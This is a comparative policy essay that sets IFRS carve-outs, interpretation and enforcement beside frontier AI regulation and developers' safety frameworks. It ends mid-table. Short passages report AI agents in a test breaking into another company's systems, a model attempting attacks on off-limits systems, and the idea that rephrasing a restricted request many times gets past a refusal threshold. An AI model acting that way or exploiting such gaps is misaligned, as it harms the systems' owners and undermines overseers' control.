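India converged its own standards with IFRS instead of adopting IFRS directly. Nobes expected the new standards to apply to large companies from 2011, but India postponed them, and they became compulsory in stages from 2016. They depart from IFRS in several places. If a company buys a business with net assets of 100 million rupees for 80 million, the 20 million difference is profit under IFRS but goes directly into equity under the Indian standard. India also removed the option to carry investment property at market value on the balance sheet. In 2019 the Reserve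 Bank of India postponed the standards for commercial banks until further notice, a much larger omission than any of these departures.

China has based its standards for listed companies on IFRS since 2007, but it prohibits reversals of impairment losses on long-lived assets. Suppose a company writes a factory down from 100 million yuan to 60 million, and its prospects then recover. Under IFRS, the company would write the value back up and report a profit. In China the write-down is permanent, as it generally is under US GAAP. Chinese regulators had seen loss-making companies take a large write-down in one year and reverse it later to show a profit and avoid delisting.

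Chinese concerns have also changed the international standard. The earlier version would have required China's state-owned enterprises to disclose their dealings with each other as related companies, which is impractical where the state owns thousands of them. China left this requirement out, and in 2009 the IASB reduced the disclosures it requires from state-controlled companies in all countries.

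### What a carve-out costs and what it achieves

How much a carve-out reduces comparability depends on whether companies must use it. Nobes reported in 2011 that only a few financial institutions had used the EU's hedging carve-out, so the accounts of nearly all listed groups in the EU probably also complied with the IASB's text. No listed company used Japan's version of the standards, so it did not reduce comparability. China's ban on reversals is compulsory, so it affects every company that would otherwise have reported a recovery.

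Despite this cost, a carve-out can save the rest of the standard. According to the Commission, the alternatives in 2004 were to exempt banks, the companies with the most financial instruments, or to start 2005 with no common rules on those instruments. Leaving out a few provisions was clearly better for investors than either, if these were the real alternatives. But the Commission had a strong reason to present its choice as the smallest possible, and some states might have accepted the original text if nobody had offered them an exception.

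Governments also use carve-outs as leverage over the standard-setter. When the European Commission adopted IAS 39, it declared that it expected the IASB to amend the fair value option by December 2004 and the hedging provisions by September 2005, according to its *Accounting standards* (2004). The IASB did narrow the option, but that is weak evidence of leverage, because it had already proposed this itself in April 2004, as a later Commission regulation acknowledges. The IASB missed the hedging deadline. Once European banks had the treatment they wanted, they had little reason to press for a settlement.

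The 2008 threat of a carve-out achieved more than either actual carve-out, and did so within days. A board that fears a carve-out will make concessions to prevent one, so the number of formal carve-outs understates how much governments influence the standard.

### Whether rules or principles attract carve-outs

Specific requirements seem more likely to be left out than broad principles. A company can tell in advance exactly what it will lose from a specific requirement, and drafters can delete one clause without disturbing the rest. The cases partly support this.

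| Provision | Who changed it | What kind of provision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on hedging core deposits (IAS 39) | EU, 2004 | Specific limit | Removed |
| Ban on moving assets out of trading (IAS 39) | IASB, under EU pressure, 2008 | Specific ban | Loosened for everyone |
| One-year limit on groups of insurance contracts (IFRS 17) | EU, 2021 | Bright line | Made optional for some policies |
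| Ban on spreading the cost of goodwill | Japan, 2015 | Specific ban | Replaced by spreading over up to 20 years |
| Bargain-purchase gains counted as profit | India, from 2016 | Specific requirement | Gain moved to equity |
| Fair value option (IAS 39) | EU, 2004 | Discretion for companies | Removed, then restored once narrower |
| Market values for investment property | India, from 2016 | Discretion for companies | Removed |
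| Reversal of impairment losses | China, from 2007 | Judgement by companies | Banned |

Five of the eight removed provisions were specific, and three gave companies a choice or depended on their judgement. Companies, particularly banks and insurers, disliked the results of most of the specific provisions and persuaded their governments to remove them. Authorities removed the other three because they did not trust companies to use the discretion honestly. Whether a provision is kept therefore depends less on its wording than on who objects to it.

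No country in the table removed a broad principle, such as the test of whether a lease transfers substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership. This doesn't prove that countries adopt principles more faithfully than rules, because a government or company that dislikes a principle can leave the text alone and interpret it to suit itself. The EU's legal test also favours removing rules, because a single numerical limit is easier to separate from a standard than the aim behind it. These eight cases are the well-known ones, so they may not be typical.

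Broad duties have also been vulnerable in AI regulation. The ban on unreasonably risky models that New York's legislators dropped was a principle. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An accounting principle mostly leaves the decision to the company, at least at first, but New York's would have given the final decision to officials and courts. Companies have reason to resist any requirement that stops them from deciding for themselves, whether it sets a numerical limit or lets a judge decide.

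### Protecting the IFRS name

The IASB cannot prevent carve-outs, but it can stop companies from hiding them. Under IAS 1, a company that follows IFRS must make an "explicit and unreserved" statement of compliance in its notes, and it may do so only if it meets every requirement. A bank that uses the EU's hedging carve-out can say that it follows IFRS "as adopted by the European Union" but not simply that it follows IFRS. The requirement moves to IAS 8 when IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 in 2027.

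The one narrow exception is that a company may depart from a requirement, explain why, and still claim compliance if following the requirement would be so misleading that it defeated the purpose of the accounts. Société Générale, a French bank, used this exception to record a multibillion-euro loss on a rogue trader's positions in its 2007 accounts, although it closed those positions in January 2008. The exception therefore lets a single company make its own carve-out, with its auditors' consent.

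In 2007 the SEC gave companies a financial reason to keep the unreserved label when it stopped requiring foreign companies to reconcile their IFRS accounts to US GAAP. The reconciled figures could differ greatly from the originals. GlaxoSmithKline, the British drug company, reported shareholders' equity of £9.6 billion for 2006 under IFRS and £34.7 billion under US GAAP, mainly because the two standards treated past mergers differently.

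The SEC's exemption from reconciliation covers only accounts that state their compliance with IFRS as issued by the IASB and carry an auditor's opinion confirming it. A company using a national version still had to reconcile. For two years, the SEC let existing registrants that relied on the EU's hedging carve-out reconcile to the IASB's text instead. A company that wanted American investors could therefore save much work by giving up the exception its government had won for it.

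Audit reports from just before that decision show that few companies advertised full compliance unless they had a reason. Nobes looked at 255 large listed companies in five countries in 2005 and 2006. None of the French or Spanish audit reports mentioned IFRS as issued by the IASB, and only 22% of the German and 17% of the British reports included a separate opinion on it. Of the 17 British companies with such an opinion, 14 were registered with the SEC or had a similar status in the United States. Deloitte audited 12 of the 17 and encouraged its clients to ask for a separate opinion, so American listing was not the only influence.

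The SEC's decision rewards only companies that want American investors. A Chinese company with no foreign listing loses nothing by following Chinese standards, and the IASB cannot make it value the label.

### Companies that signed all, part or none of the EU Code

AI developers can choose which of the three separately written chapters of the EU's Code of Practice to sign. The chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

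xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This carve-out would pass the Commission's 2004 test, since the safety chapter works without the other two, and it costs little for frontier safety because xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk.

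Meta did not sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta had still not signed in September 2026.

The AI Act also binds companies that did not sign the code of practice, so xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, and Meta must do so for all its duties. This resembles the SEC's old reconciliation requirement, in that a company may use its own method but must do extra work to prove that the result is equivalent. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that when the code came into use, observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

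The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. The requests show that the office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the office holds to this, it will judge even companies that rejected the code against it. Signing does not exempt a company from scrutiny either. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

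Under IAS 1, a bank that leaves out one provision for its own convenience cannot make an unreserved statement of compliance. The code has no equivalent rule. The Commission's list separates xAI from the full signatories, but nothing requires a company to tell customers which chapters it left out. ISO/IEC 42001 is looser still, because a company that justifies leaving out some of the standard's controls can hold the same certificate as one that applies them all.

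### Military and national-security exclusions

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever builds or uses them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, also excludes national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect their national security.

The word "exclusively" matters for frontier models because companies usually sell them for many purposes. If a developer sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry, the Act's duties apply to the developer because the model is on the European market, but not to the ministry's military use. If the developer trains a version only for the ministry, the Act does not cover that version, even if it is the more dangerous of the two.

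The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses is closer to the proposal to exempt banks from IAS 39 than to the narrow carve-outs the EU chose, because it leaves out a whole class of users, including some with the strongest interest in dangerous capabilities. The exclusion probably made the Act possible, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and few governments would have let the EU supervise their armed forces. Its effect on comparability is harder to judge than in accounting. An analyst can see from a bank's notes that it used a carve-out, but a government has reasons not to disclose which models its military uses or how it tests them.

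### State laws that yield to federal rules

Several frontier AI laws in the United States let developers comply by following another text instead. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are substantially similar to the state's requirements or more rigorous. A large developer that can show it follows them is then treated as complying with the state's rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Illinois has a similar clause. Both states therefore decide which federal texts are good enough, much as the EU decides which standards to endorse.

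The federal government has tried to take that decision away from the states. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the agency can override state law without one.

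Congress has not passed one either. In June, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a draft, the Great American AI Act. Its requirements for frontier models closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would displace so much state law.

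The two representatives are also behind the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten before Democrats take control of the House in January. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

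Officials could easily apply a floor to reporting deadlines, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. They would struggle with requirements that differ in more than one way. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report any theft of model weights, while a state gave them 72 hours but counted a theft only if someone was hurt. The state's deadline would be stricter, but its definition of theft would be narrower, and a developer could argue for whichever law it preferred. California and Illinois would face the same problem in deciding whether a federal text is "substantially" similar or equivalent to their own.

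## How the same text comes to be read differently

A country can adopt a standard word for word and its companies may still report differently from those in other countries. In accounting this usually happens for one of four reasons. The standard may let companies choose between methods, or it may use a word that takes judgement to apply. A translation may make a word stronger or weaker. Accountants who have worked under a national standard for decades also tend to keep their old practices wherever the new text allows.

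### Options that companies settle by habit

Some international standards offer an explicit choice. The standard on investment property, for example, lets a company carry a building at market value or at cost. Suppose two companies own identical office blocks that cost £100 million each, and each block rises in value to £104 million during the year. The company using market value adds £4 million to its profit. The company using cost deducts £2 million for depreciation, if it expects the block to last 50 years. Their profits differ by £6 million, though both companies comply with IFRS.

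In 2010 Erlend Kvaal and Christopher Nobes tested whether companies make such choices along national lines. They read 232 annual reports by leading companies in the five largest stock markets that used IFRS: Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Most of the reports covered 2005 or 2006, when companies outside Germany were using IFRS for the first time. Kvaal and Nobes recorded what each company did on 16 matters where IFRS allowed more than one policy. The mix of choices differed between the five countries, and companies tended to keep their old national method if IFRS permitted it.

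Under the same international standards, British and Australian companies mostly arranged the balance sheet to arrive at net assets, while French, German and Spanish companies set total assets against equity and liabilities. Spanish companies usually listed costs by type, such as wages and materials, while British companies grouped them by function, such as administration. The difference over pensions was more serious. When a pension fund did worse than expected, most British companies kept the loss out of profit and took it straight to equity, as their old national standard had required, but most French and Spanish companies at first did not.

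Some of these differences hardly matter, because an analyst can rearrange a balance sheet in a few minutes. Stadler and Nobes (2014), in *The influence of country, industry, and topic factors on IFRS policy choice*, studied the largest companies in ten jurisdictions and found that country influenced their IFRS policy choices more than industry or topic did. Country was particularly influential when the choice did not affect an important accounting number, so national habit has less influence on the choices that matter most to investors.

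Habits also fade slowly. In 2012 Kvaal and Nobes published a follow-up using the 2008 and 2009 accounts of just over 200 of the same companies. The Australian and British companies had changed little. The French and Spanish companies had made more changes since the switch to IFRS than during it, nearly all of them away from their old national requirements. Eleven French and four Spanish companies, for example, had started to keep pension gains and losses out of profit. Kvaal and Nobes suggest that these companies were learning what IFRS allowed, though they also consider other explanations. Even so, they found clear national patterns. IFRS slows the change, because a company may switch policy only under certain conditions and must disclose the switch.

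Some old differences in company accounts remain even though companies no longer choose them. Before 1998, a British company that bought another usually deducted the goodwill from equity at once, while a French company spread the cost over several years. Suppose each paid €100 million for goodwill at the start of 1994, and the French company spread it over 20 years. When the French company moved to IFRS in 2004, €50 million was left on its balance sheet. IFRS bans spreading the cost any further, so the French company will show €50 million and the British company nothing until the business the French company bought loses value.

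### Words that readers turn into different numbers

Accounting standards often express probabilities in words. Under the international standard on provisions, a company facing a lawsuit must record a liability if it will "probably" have to pay, which means more likely than not. If payment is less likely than that, the company must describe the lawsuit in its notes unless the chance of paying is "remote", which the IASB does not define. Suppose a company's lawyers put the chance of losing a €10 million case at 8%. An accountant who takes "remote" to mean below 10% leaves the case out of the notes, while one who takes it to mean below 5% discloses it.

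In a 2003 study, Timothy Doupnik and Martin Richter asked American and German accountants to assign percentages to expressions of likelihood from the international accounting standards. Some of the Germans read the expressions in English, and others read them in German translation. The groups gave significantly different percentages for some expressions. Translation explained part of the gap, but Americans and Germans also differed when they read the same English words, so better translation would remove only some of the disagreement.

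The European Union publishes IFRS in each of its official languages, and every version has equal legal force. A German accountant who applies the German text correctly has followed the law, even if a reader of the English text would have reached a different answer. A numerical limit such as "within 72 hours" is much less likely to change meaning in translation than an adverb.

### Greek bonds in 2011

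In the summer of 2011, European banks and insurers had to decide how much they had lost on Greek government bonds. Greece could no longer borrow at affordable rates, and its bonds were trading at around half their face value. On 21 July, euro-area leaders and financial institutions outlined a plan for private investors to exchange bonds due by 2020 for new ones, at an estimated loss of 21%.

Many institutions classified the bonds as "available for sale" under IAS 39. Once there was objective evidence that such a bond had lost value, the holder had to write it down to fair value and charge the loss to profit. Fair value meant the market price if the market was active, but the holder could estimate it with a model if the market was inactive.

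The French bank BNP Paribas treated the market as inactive and wrote its bonds down by 21%, in line with the exchange plan. Royal Bank of Scotland used market prices and wrote its bonds down by about half. Some institutions recorded no loss on bonds due after 2020, because the plan did not cover them.

Suppose a bank had paid the full €1 billion face value for its Greek bonds, of which €600 million were due by 2020.

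| How the bank read the standard | Loss reported |
|---|---|
| The market is active, so use the price of 50% | €500 million |
| The market is inactive, so apply the plan's 21% to every bond | €210 million |
| The market is inactive, and only bonds in the plan have lost value | €126 million |

Hans Hoogervorst, the IASB's new chair, wrote to the European Securities and Markets Authority on 4 August. He argued that trading had declined but not stopped, so institutions should not have replaced market prices with their own models. He also objected to leaving out the later bonds, since the same government had to repay them.

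Banks that valued their Greek bonds with a model had an argument for doing so, because prices in a thin market can reflect a few desperate sellers and the standard did not say how few trades make a market inactive. But using a model also produced a smaller loss, and the market prices turned out to be more accurate. By the third quarter of 2011, BNP Paribas had written its Greek bonds down by 60%. Hans Hoogervorst, the IASB's chairman, could only write a letter, because the IASB has no power to correct a bank's accounts.

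### The committee that answers questions

The IASB can settle what its standards mean through the IFRS Interpretations Committee, whose 14 voting members are drawn from auditors, companies and other users of the standards. Anyone can send the committee a question. It considers whether the problem is widespread and makes a material difference to accounts, whether the standard needs to change, and whether a narrow answer would be enough.

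When the IFRS Interpretations Committee decides that a question needs new text, it can recommend a small amendment or draft a formal interpretation, which binds companies as a standard does once the IASB approves it. By 2017 the numbering of these interpretations had reached only 23. Far more often, the committee publishes an agenda decision, which explains why it will not write anything new. Sometimes the reason is that few companies have the problem, or that the question is so broad that only the board can deal with it. Most often, the committee concludes that the existing text already contains the answer.

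The committee is reluctant to add text because answering every question that way would give IFRS the layers of guidance that made the old American lease and derivatives standards so long. But its agenda decisions usually set out its reasoning, and companies have to follow that reasoning because it explains what the standard already requires. Since 2020 the committee has published these decisions only if the IASB does not object.

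A 2021 decision by the IFRS Interpretations Committee shows how interpretation can turn a principle into a rule. Under the standard on intangible assets, a company may record an asset only if it controls that asset. Many companies had paid to configure software that ran on a supplier's servers, and had recorded the cost as an asset. The committee concluded that the customer usually controls no such asset and should therefore charge the cost to profit when it receives the service. A company that had planned to spread a $12 million cost over six years, at $2 million a year, would have to charge it all at once. Accountants now have a fairly definite rule for cloud software, although the IASB did not change the standard.

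### How AI developers read the Seoul commitment

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments have no committee to ask what makes a risk "intolerable", so each decides for itself in its own safety framework.

The leading companies mostly kept the frameworks they already had, much as the companies in Kvaal and Nobes's sample kept their existing practices. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, both before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind published its first in the month of the summit, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress towards the Seoul promises, it cited the framework it had published five months before making them.

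The frameworks differ even on how much harm they aim to prevent. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a catastrophic risk means something like an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers harms that include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from one incident. Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025 version) uses the phrase "severe scale" and gives no number.

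| Framework | Biological or chemical capability that counts | What the company does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons that could be catastrophic | Keeps protections at least as strong as its existing ones |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Withholds release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
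| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | The same | Withholds release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Help to attackers with low to medium resources | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Suppose a model could help a novice carry out a poisoning that killed 200 people. That would meet the harm threshold in OpenAI's legal framework, but not OpenAI's older definition of severe harm or Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk. Both companies say they deal with smaller harms through other policies, so the model might still have safeguards. But an outsider who compared the two companies' statements that risk is low would be comparing claims about different levels of harm.

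The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's 2025 framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help, a new model would not uniquely enable the scenario but would still exceed OpenAI's baseline. A threshold with a moving baseline like Meta's therefore rises as dangerous capabilities spread, unlike one with a fixed baseline.

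xAI took yet another approach in August 2025 by setting a bright line. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. Anyone can check that number, but it measures how often the model refuses and not how dangerous its answers are. An attacker who rephrased a request 20 times could still expect to get an answer about once if the model only just passed.

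Anthropic and OpenAI both set numerical thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the numbers are far apart. Anthropic's threshold is met if the company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress and the automation of research plausibly explains much of it. OpenAI's highest threshold, called Critical, is met if models produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. A developer that now needed ten weeks would have doubled its speed, which would probably meet Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's.

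### What a company does when it reaches its own threshold

Both companies reached one of their highest thresholds in the autumn of 2026 and had to interpret their own wording. OpenAI had written that if a model became Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach that level, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement.

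OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks in the summer, after AI agents in one of its tests broke into another company's systems. It then continued smaller work under tighter controls while it strengthened the safeguards. As evidence that the safeguards worked, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, the previous model tried to attack off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

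These are large improvements, but the framework doesn't specify what refusal rate is sufficient. Under the framework, OpenAI also decides when a model becomes Critical, and it had already built the safeguards before it made that decision. Two weeks before the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

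Anthropic interpreted its research threshold in two ways within two days. On 9 November it published an assessment of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. On 10 November it told the SEC, in a filing for its stock market listing, that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements can both be true, because the filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models.

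Anthropic promises a full outside review when one of its risk reports covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information. It defines such a model as one that it concludes has crossed the research threshold. A strict reader could say that Anthropic has crossed the threshold without yet having a model that triggers this promise. But another part of the policy includes outside review in the company's plans for reaching the threshold, so other readings are possible. An Anthropic employee, the officer responsible for the policy, makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

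The promises themselves have also changed. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only if it clearly leads its competitors.

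Google DeepMind has also changed its scale. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and adds lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. The lower levels give earlier warning but make Google's scale harder to match to anyone else's. The analysis of that version praises the change but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

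### One company text for two legal systems

OpenAI intends its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve both as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must have under the EU's Code of Practice. In it, OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

The result mostly follows whichever law is broader on each point. It covers harmful manipulation, which is a European concern and is not in OpenAI's older framework, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to handle it mainly by monitoring models after release. California's definition of a catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while OpenAI's summary of the harms mentions only deaths. An incident that killed ten people and seriously injured 60 would meet California's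 threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI could reply that its text includes everything California counts as catastrophic, so the omission is probably harmless, but it shows how a paraphrase can unintentionally narrow a definition.

More significantly, OpenAI lowered the harm in question from thousands of deaths to 50 in the legal framework but did not lower the biological thresholds to match. Tier 2 uses nearly the same words as the High level in the *Preparedness Framework*, and Tier 3 nearly the same as Critical. OpenAI may be right that a model that cannot help novices make known weapons is also unlikely to contribute to 50 deaths. But the framework gives no reason for leaving the thresholds nearly unchanged, and a regulator could ask for one.

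The same text will be read differently because two regulators will interpret it. OpenAI's American company answers to California and its Irish company to the EU. If OpenAI decides that a model's remaining risk is "acceptable", European officials can question that judgment under the Code, whereas California's law mainly requires OpenAI to publish its approach and follow it. Some duties apply only in Europe, such as checking every six months whether a model's report needs updating.

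Anthropic instead handled this problem by using "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its main policy and dealing with the legal definitions in separate documents. That keeps the policy focused on the worst outcomes, but a reader has to compare several documents to learn what Anthropic has promised to whom. Neither approach lets an outsider compare the two companies directly.

### Who could give a binding answer

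No one currently has the authority to settle what a shared phrase means for all frontier developers. The EU's Court of Justice can give a final reading of the AI Act for every member state, and state courts can do the same for California's law, but their rulings don't bind each other. The British and South Korean governments, which led the Seoul commitments, set up no body to interpret them. The Paris Declaration lets each country's authorities decide which standards to recognise.

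The accounting committee can settle questions because one board owns the text and regulators and auditors in many countries treat the committee's answers as part of it. AI has bodies that could do part of this work. The network of government AI institutes has the technical knowledge but no authority over companies. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could bind only its members. ISO and IEC could clarify ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard contains no threshold for intolerable risk.

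Some companies want an outside judge, at least in principle. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise the evidence they accept. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that choosing the right thresholds would need input from governments. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that in late November OpenAI proposed common limits for all developers, based partly on how well a model predicts text, but left the exact threshold open. A shared measure would help only if someone also had the power to decide when a model had reached the limit.

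Speed would be a problem for any such body. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A committee that took six months over a question could easily rule on wording the company had already replaced. The accounting committee avoids this because companies cannot edit IFRS. An AI committee would likewise need the thresholds to be in a common text that developers apply but do not control. As a smaller first step, governments could publish joint answers to questions that several laws share, such as whether an expected capability counts as a threshold crossed. Those answers would bind companies only where a national regulator chose to follow them.

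## How enforcement differs under the same standard

The IASB could do no more than write a letter about the Greek bonds because, under a shared standard, one body writes the text and each country checks its own companies. Countries differ greatly in the staff, legal power and enthusiasm they bring to enforcement.

### The layers of enforcement in accounting

Suppose a manufacturer records a €5 million sale in December, although the goods don't leave its warehouse until January. Its internal controls might catch the mistake, for example if the accounting system refuses to record a sale without a shipping document. If they don't, the outside auditor may compare a sample of late December sales with the delivery records. A securities regulator reading the published accounts may ask why sales jumped at the end of the year and order a correction. Investors who lost money may sue, or prosecutors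 may bring fraud charges, and a court decides.

Each layer of enforcement is more independent than the one before it but sees less. The company's clerks handle every invoice, but they answer to managers who want the sale. Auditors see a sample, and the company pays them. Regulators usually start from the published accounts, and courts hear only cases that somebody brings, often years later. The outer layers therefore work mainly by making the inner ones more careful. An auditor who expects a regulator to read the file, or a shareholder to sue, has a reason to insist on a correction that the company doesn't want.

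The IASB writes the standards but does not enforce them at any level. Regulators and courts get their powers from national law, and no government has let an international body inspect its companies' books or fine them. Even for a company's statement of full compliance with IFRS, which the IASB wrote to protect its name, it relies on national auditors and regulators to catch false claims.

These checks are still needed even when companies have long experience with a standard. Australian companies have used IFRS since 2005, but *ASIC flags ongoing reporting and audit shortcomings* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in October the country's securities regulator was still warning companies and auditors about basic requirements they had not met.

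### Good standards with old incentives

Ray Ball, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, warned about uneven enforcement soon after Europe switched to IFRS. In *International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS)*, Ball (2006) called it an extraordinary success that almost 100 countries had agreed to adopt the standards. But he argued that countries would inevitably apply them differently because most market and political forces would remain local, and that a "veneer of uniformity" could hide the differences. An analyst comparing an Italian company with a British one in 2003 knew that their accounts followed different standards, but by 2006 might wrongly assume that the accounts were comparable.

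*Incentives versus standards* (Ball, Robin and Wu, 2003) studied Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whose accounting standards came from British, American and international sources. Many accountants considered these standards better than those of code-law countries such as Germany and Japan, where the government writes the accounting code. The paper judged the quality of accounts by how soon companies reported economic gains and especially losses. If a factory loses its main customer this year, prompt accounts show the damage this year, while slow ones spread it over the next five years. By this measure, companies in the four East Asian economies reported no better than companies under code law.

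Their explanation was that managers and auditors had little reason to use the standards well. Chicago Booth's *Accounting Abroad*, which reports on Ball's research, describes economies built on family networks and personal ties, where auditors gained little from being objective and did not fear lawsuits. China allowed a closer comparison, because companies there with foreign shareholders prepared two sets of accounts. Chinese auditors checked one under Chinese rules, and a large international audit firm checked the other under international standards. Ball found that the international set was no better at reflecting economic losses.

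Holthausen (2003) replied that the evidence was consistent with incentives and enforcement mattering as well as standards, but found the study's notion of quality problematic. Prompt reporting of losses is most useful to outside shareholders, who have no other way to learn of them. Late reporting of losses may do less harm in a company whose family owners sit on the board. So the study is good evidence that standards alone don't change reporting, but weaker evidence about which country's accounts served their readers best.

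Ball thought that the most important reform was to let shareholders and lenders sue managers and auditors, and that politicians should stay out of financial reporting as far as possible. In 2005, several European countries instead strengthened their public reviewers when they adopted IFRS.

### Separating the standards from their enforcement

*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) covers more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries. After IFRS became compulsory, their shares became easier to trade, by about 3% to 6% on several measures. The gains appeared only in countries where legal enforcement was strong and companies had reason to be transparent. Companies that had chosen IFRS years earlier also gained when it became compulsory, even though their own standards had not changed.

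Two members of that team investigated the puzzle with a colleague in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013). They collected quarterly data from 2001 to 2009 on companies in 56 countries, 35 of which adopted IFRS, to test four explanations for the gains. IFRS might have caused them directly, or only in countries with strong institutions. They might also have come from stricter enforcement that some countries introduced alongside IFRS, or from something unrelated to accounting, such as the new European laws on insider trading.

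Christensen and colleagues measured liquidity, meaning how cheaply investors can trade a company's shares. A dealer who buys a share at €9.95 and sells it at €10.05 has a spread of 1%, which was the median in their data. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that the other party knows more about the company than they do, so better accounts should narrow it. The researchers used the spread by itself and a combined measure of four trading costs.

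A survey of national regulators and technical partners at the audit firm PwC, checked against public records, found that five European countries substantially changed enforcement as they adopted IFRS: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. (Norway is outside the EU but adopts its securities laws.) The main sign of a substantial change was that a regulator had started choosing accounts to review instead of waiting for complaints. In Finland, nobody had enforced accounting standards before 2005. Germany set up a private review panel that examined about 130 companies a year, found errors in roughly a third of them, and published the errors.

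Companies' financial years ended at different times, which helped rule out unrelated events. A company whose year ended in December published its first compulsory IFRS accounts in early 2006, while one whose year ended in June did so in the second half of that year. If a new insider trading law had made all shares easier to trade in March 2006, both companies would have gained at once. A gain that came to each company only after its first IFRS accounts was probably related to financial reporting.

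On the combined measure, the results differed sharply between groups of countries.

| Group | Change in liquidity |
|---|---|
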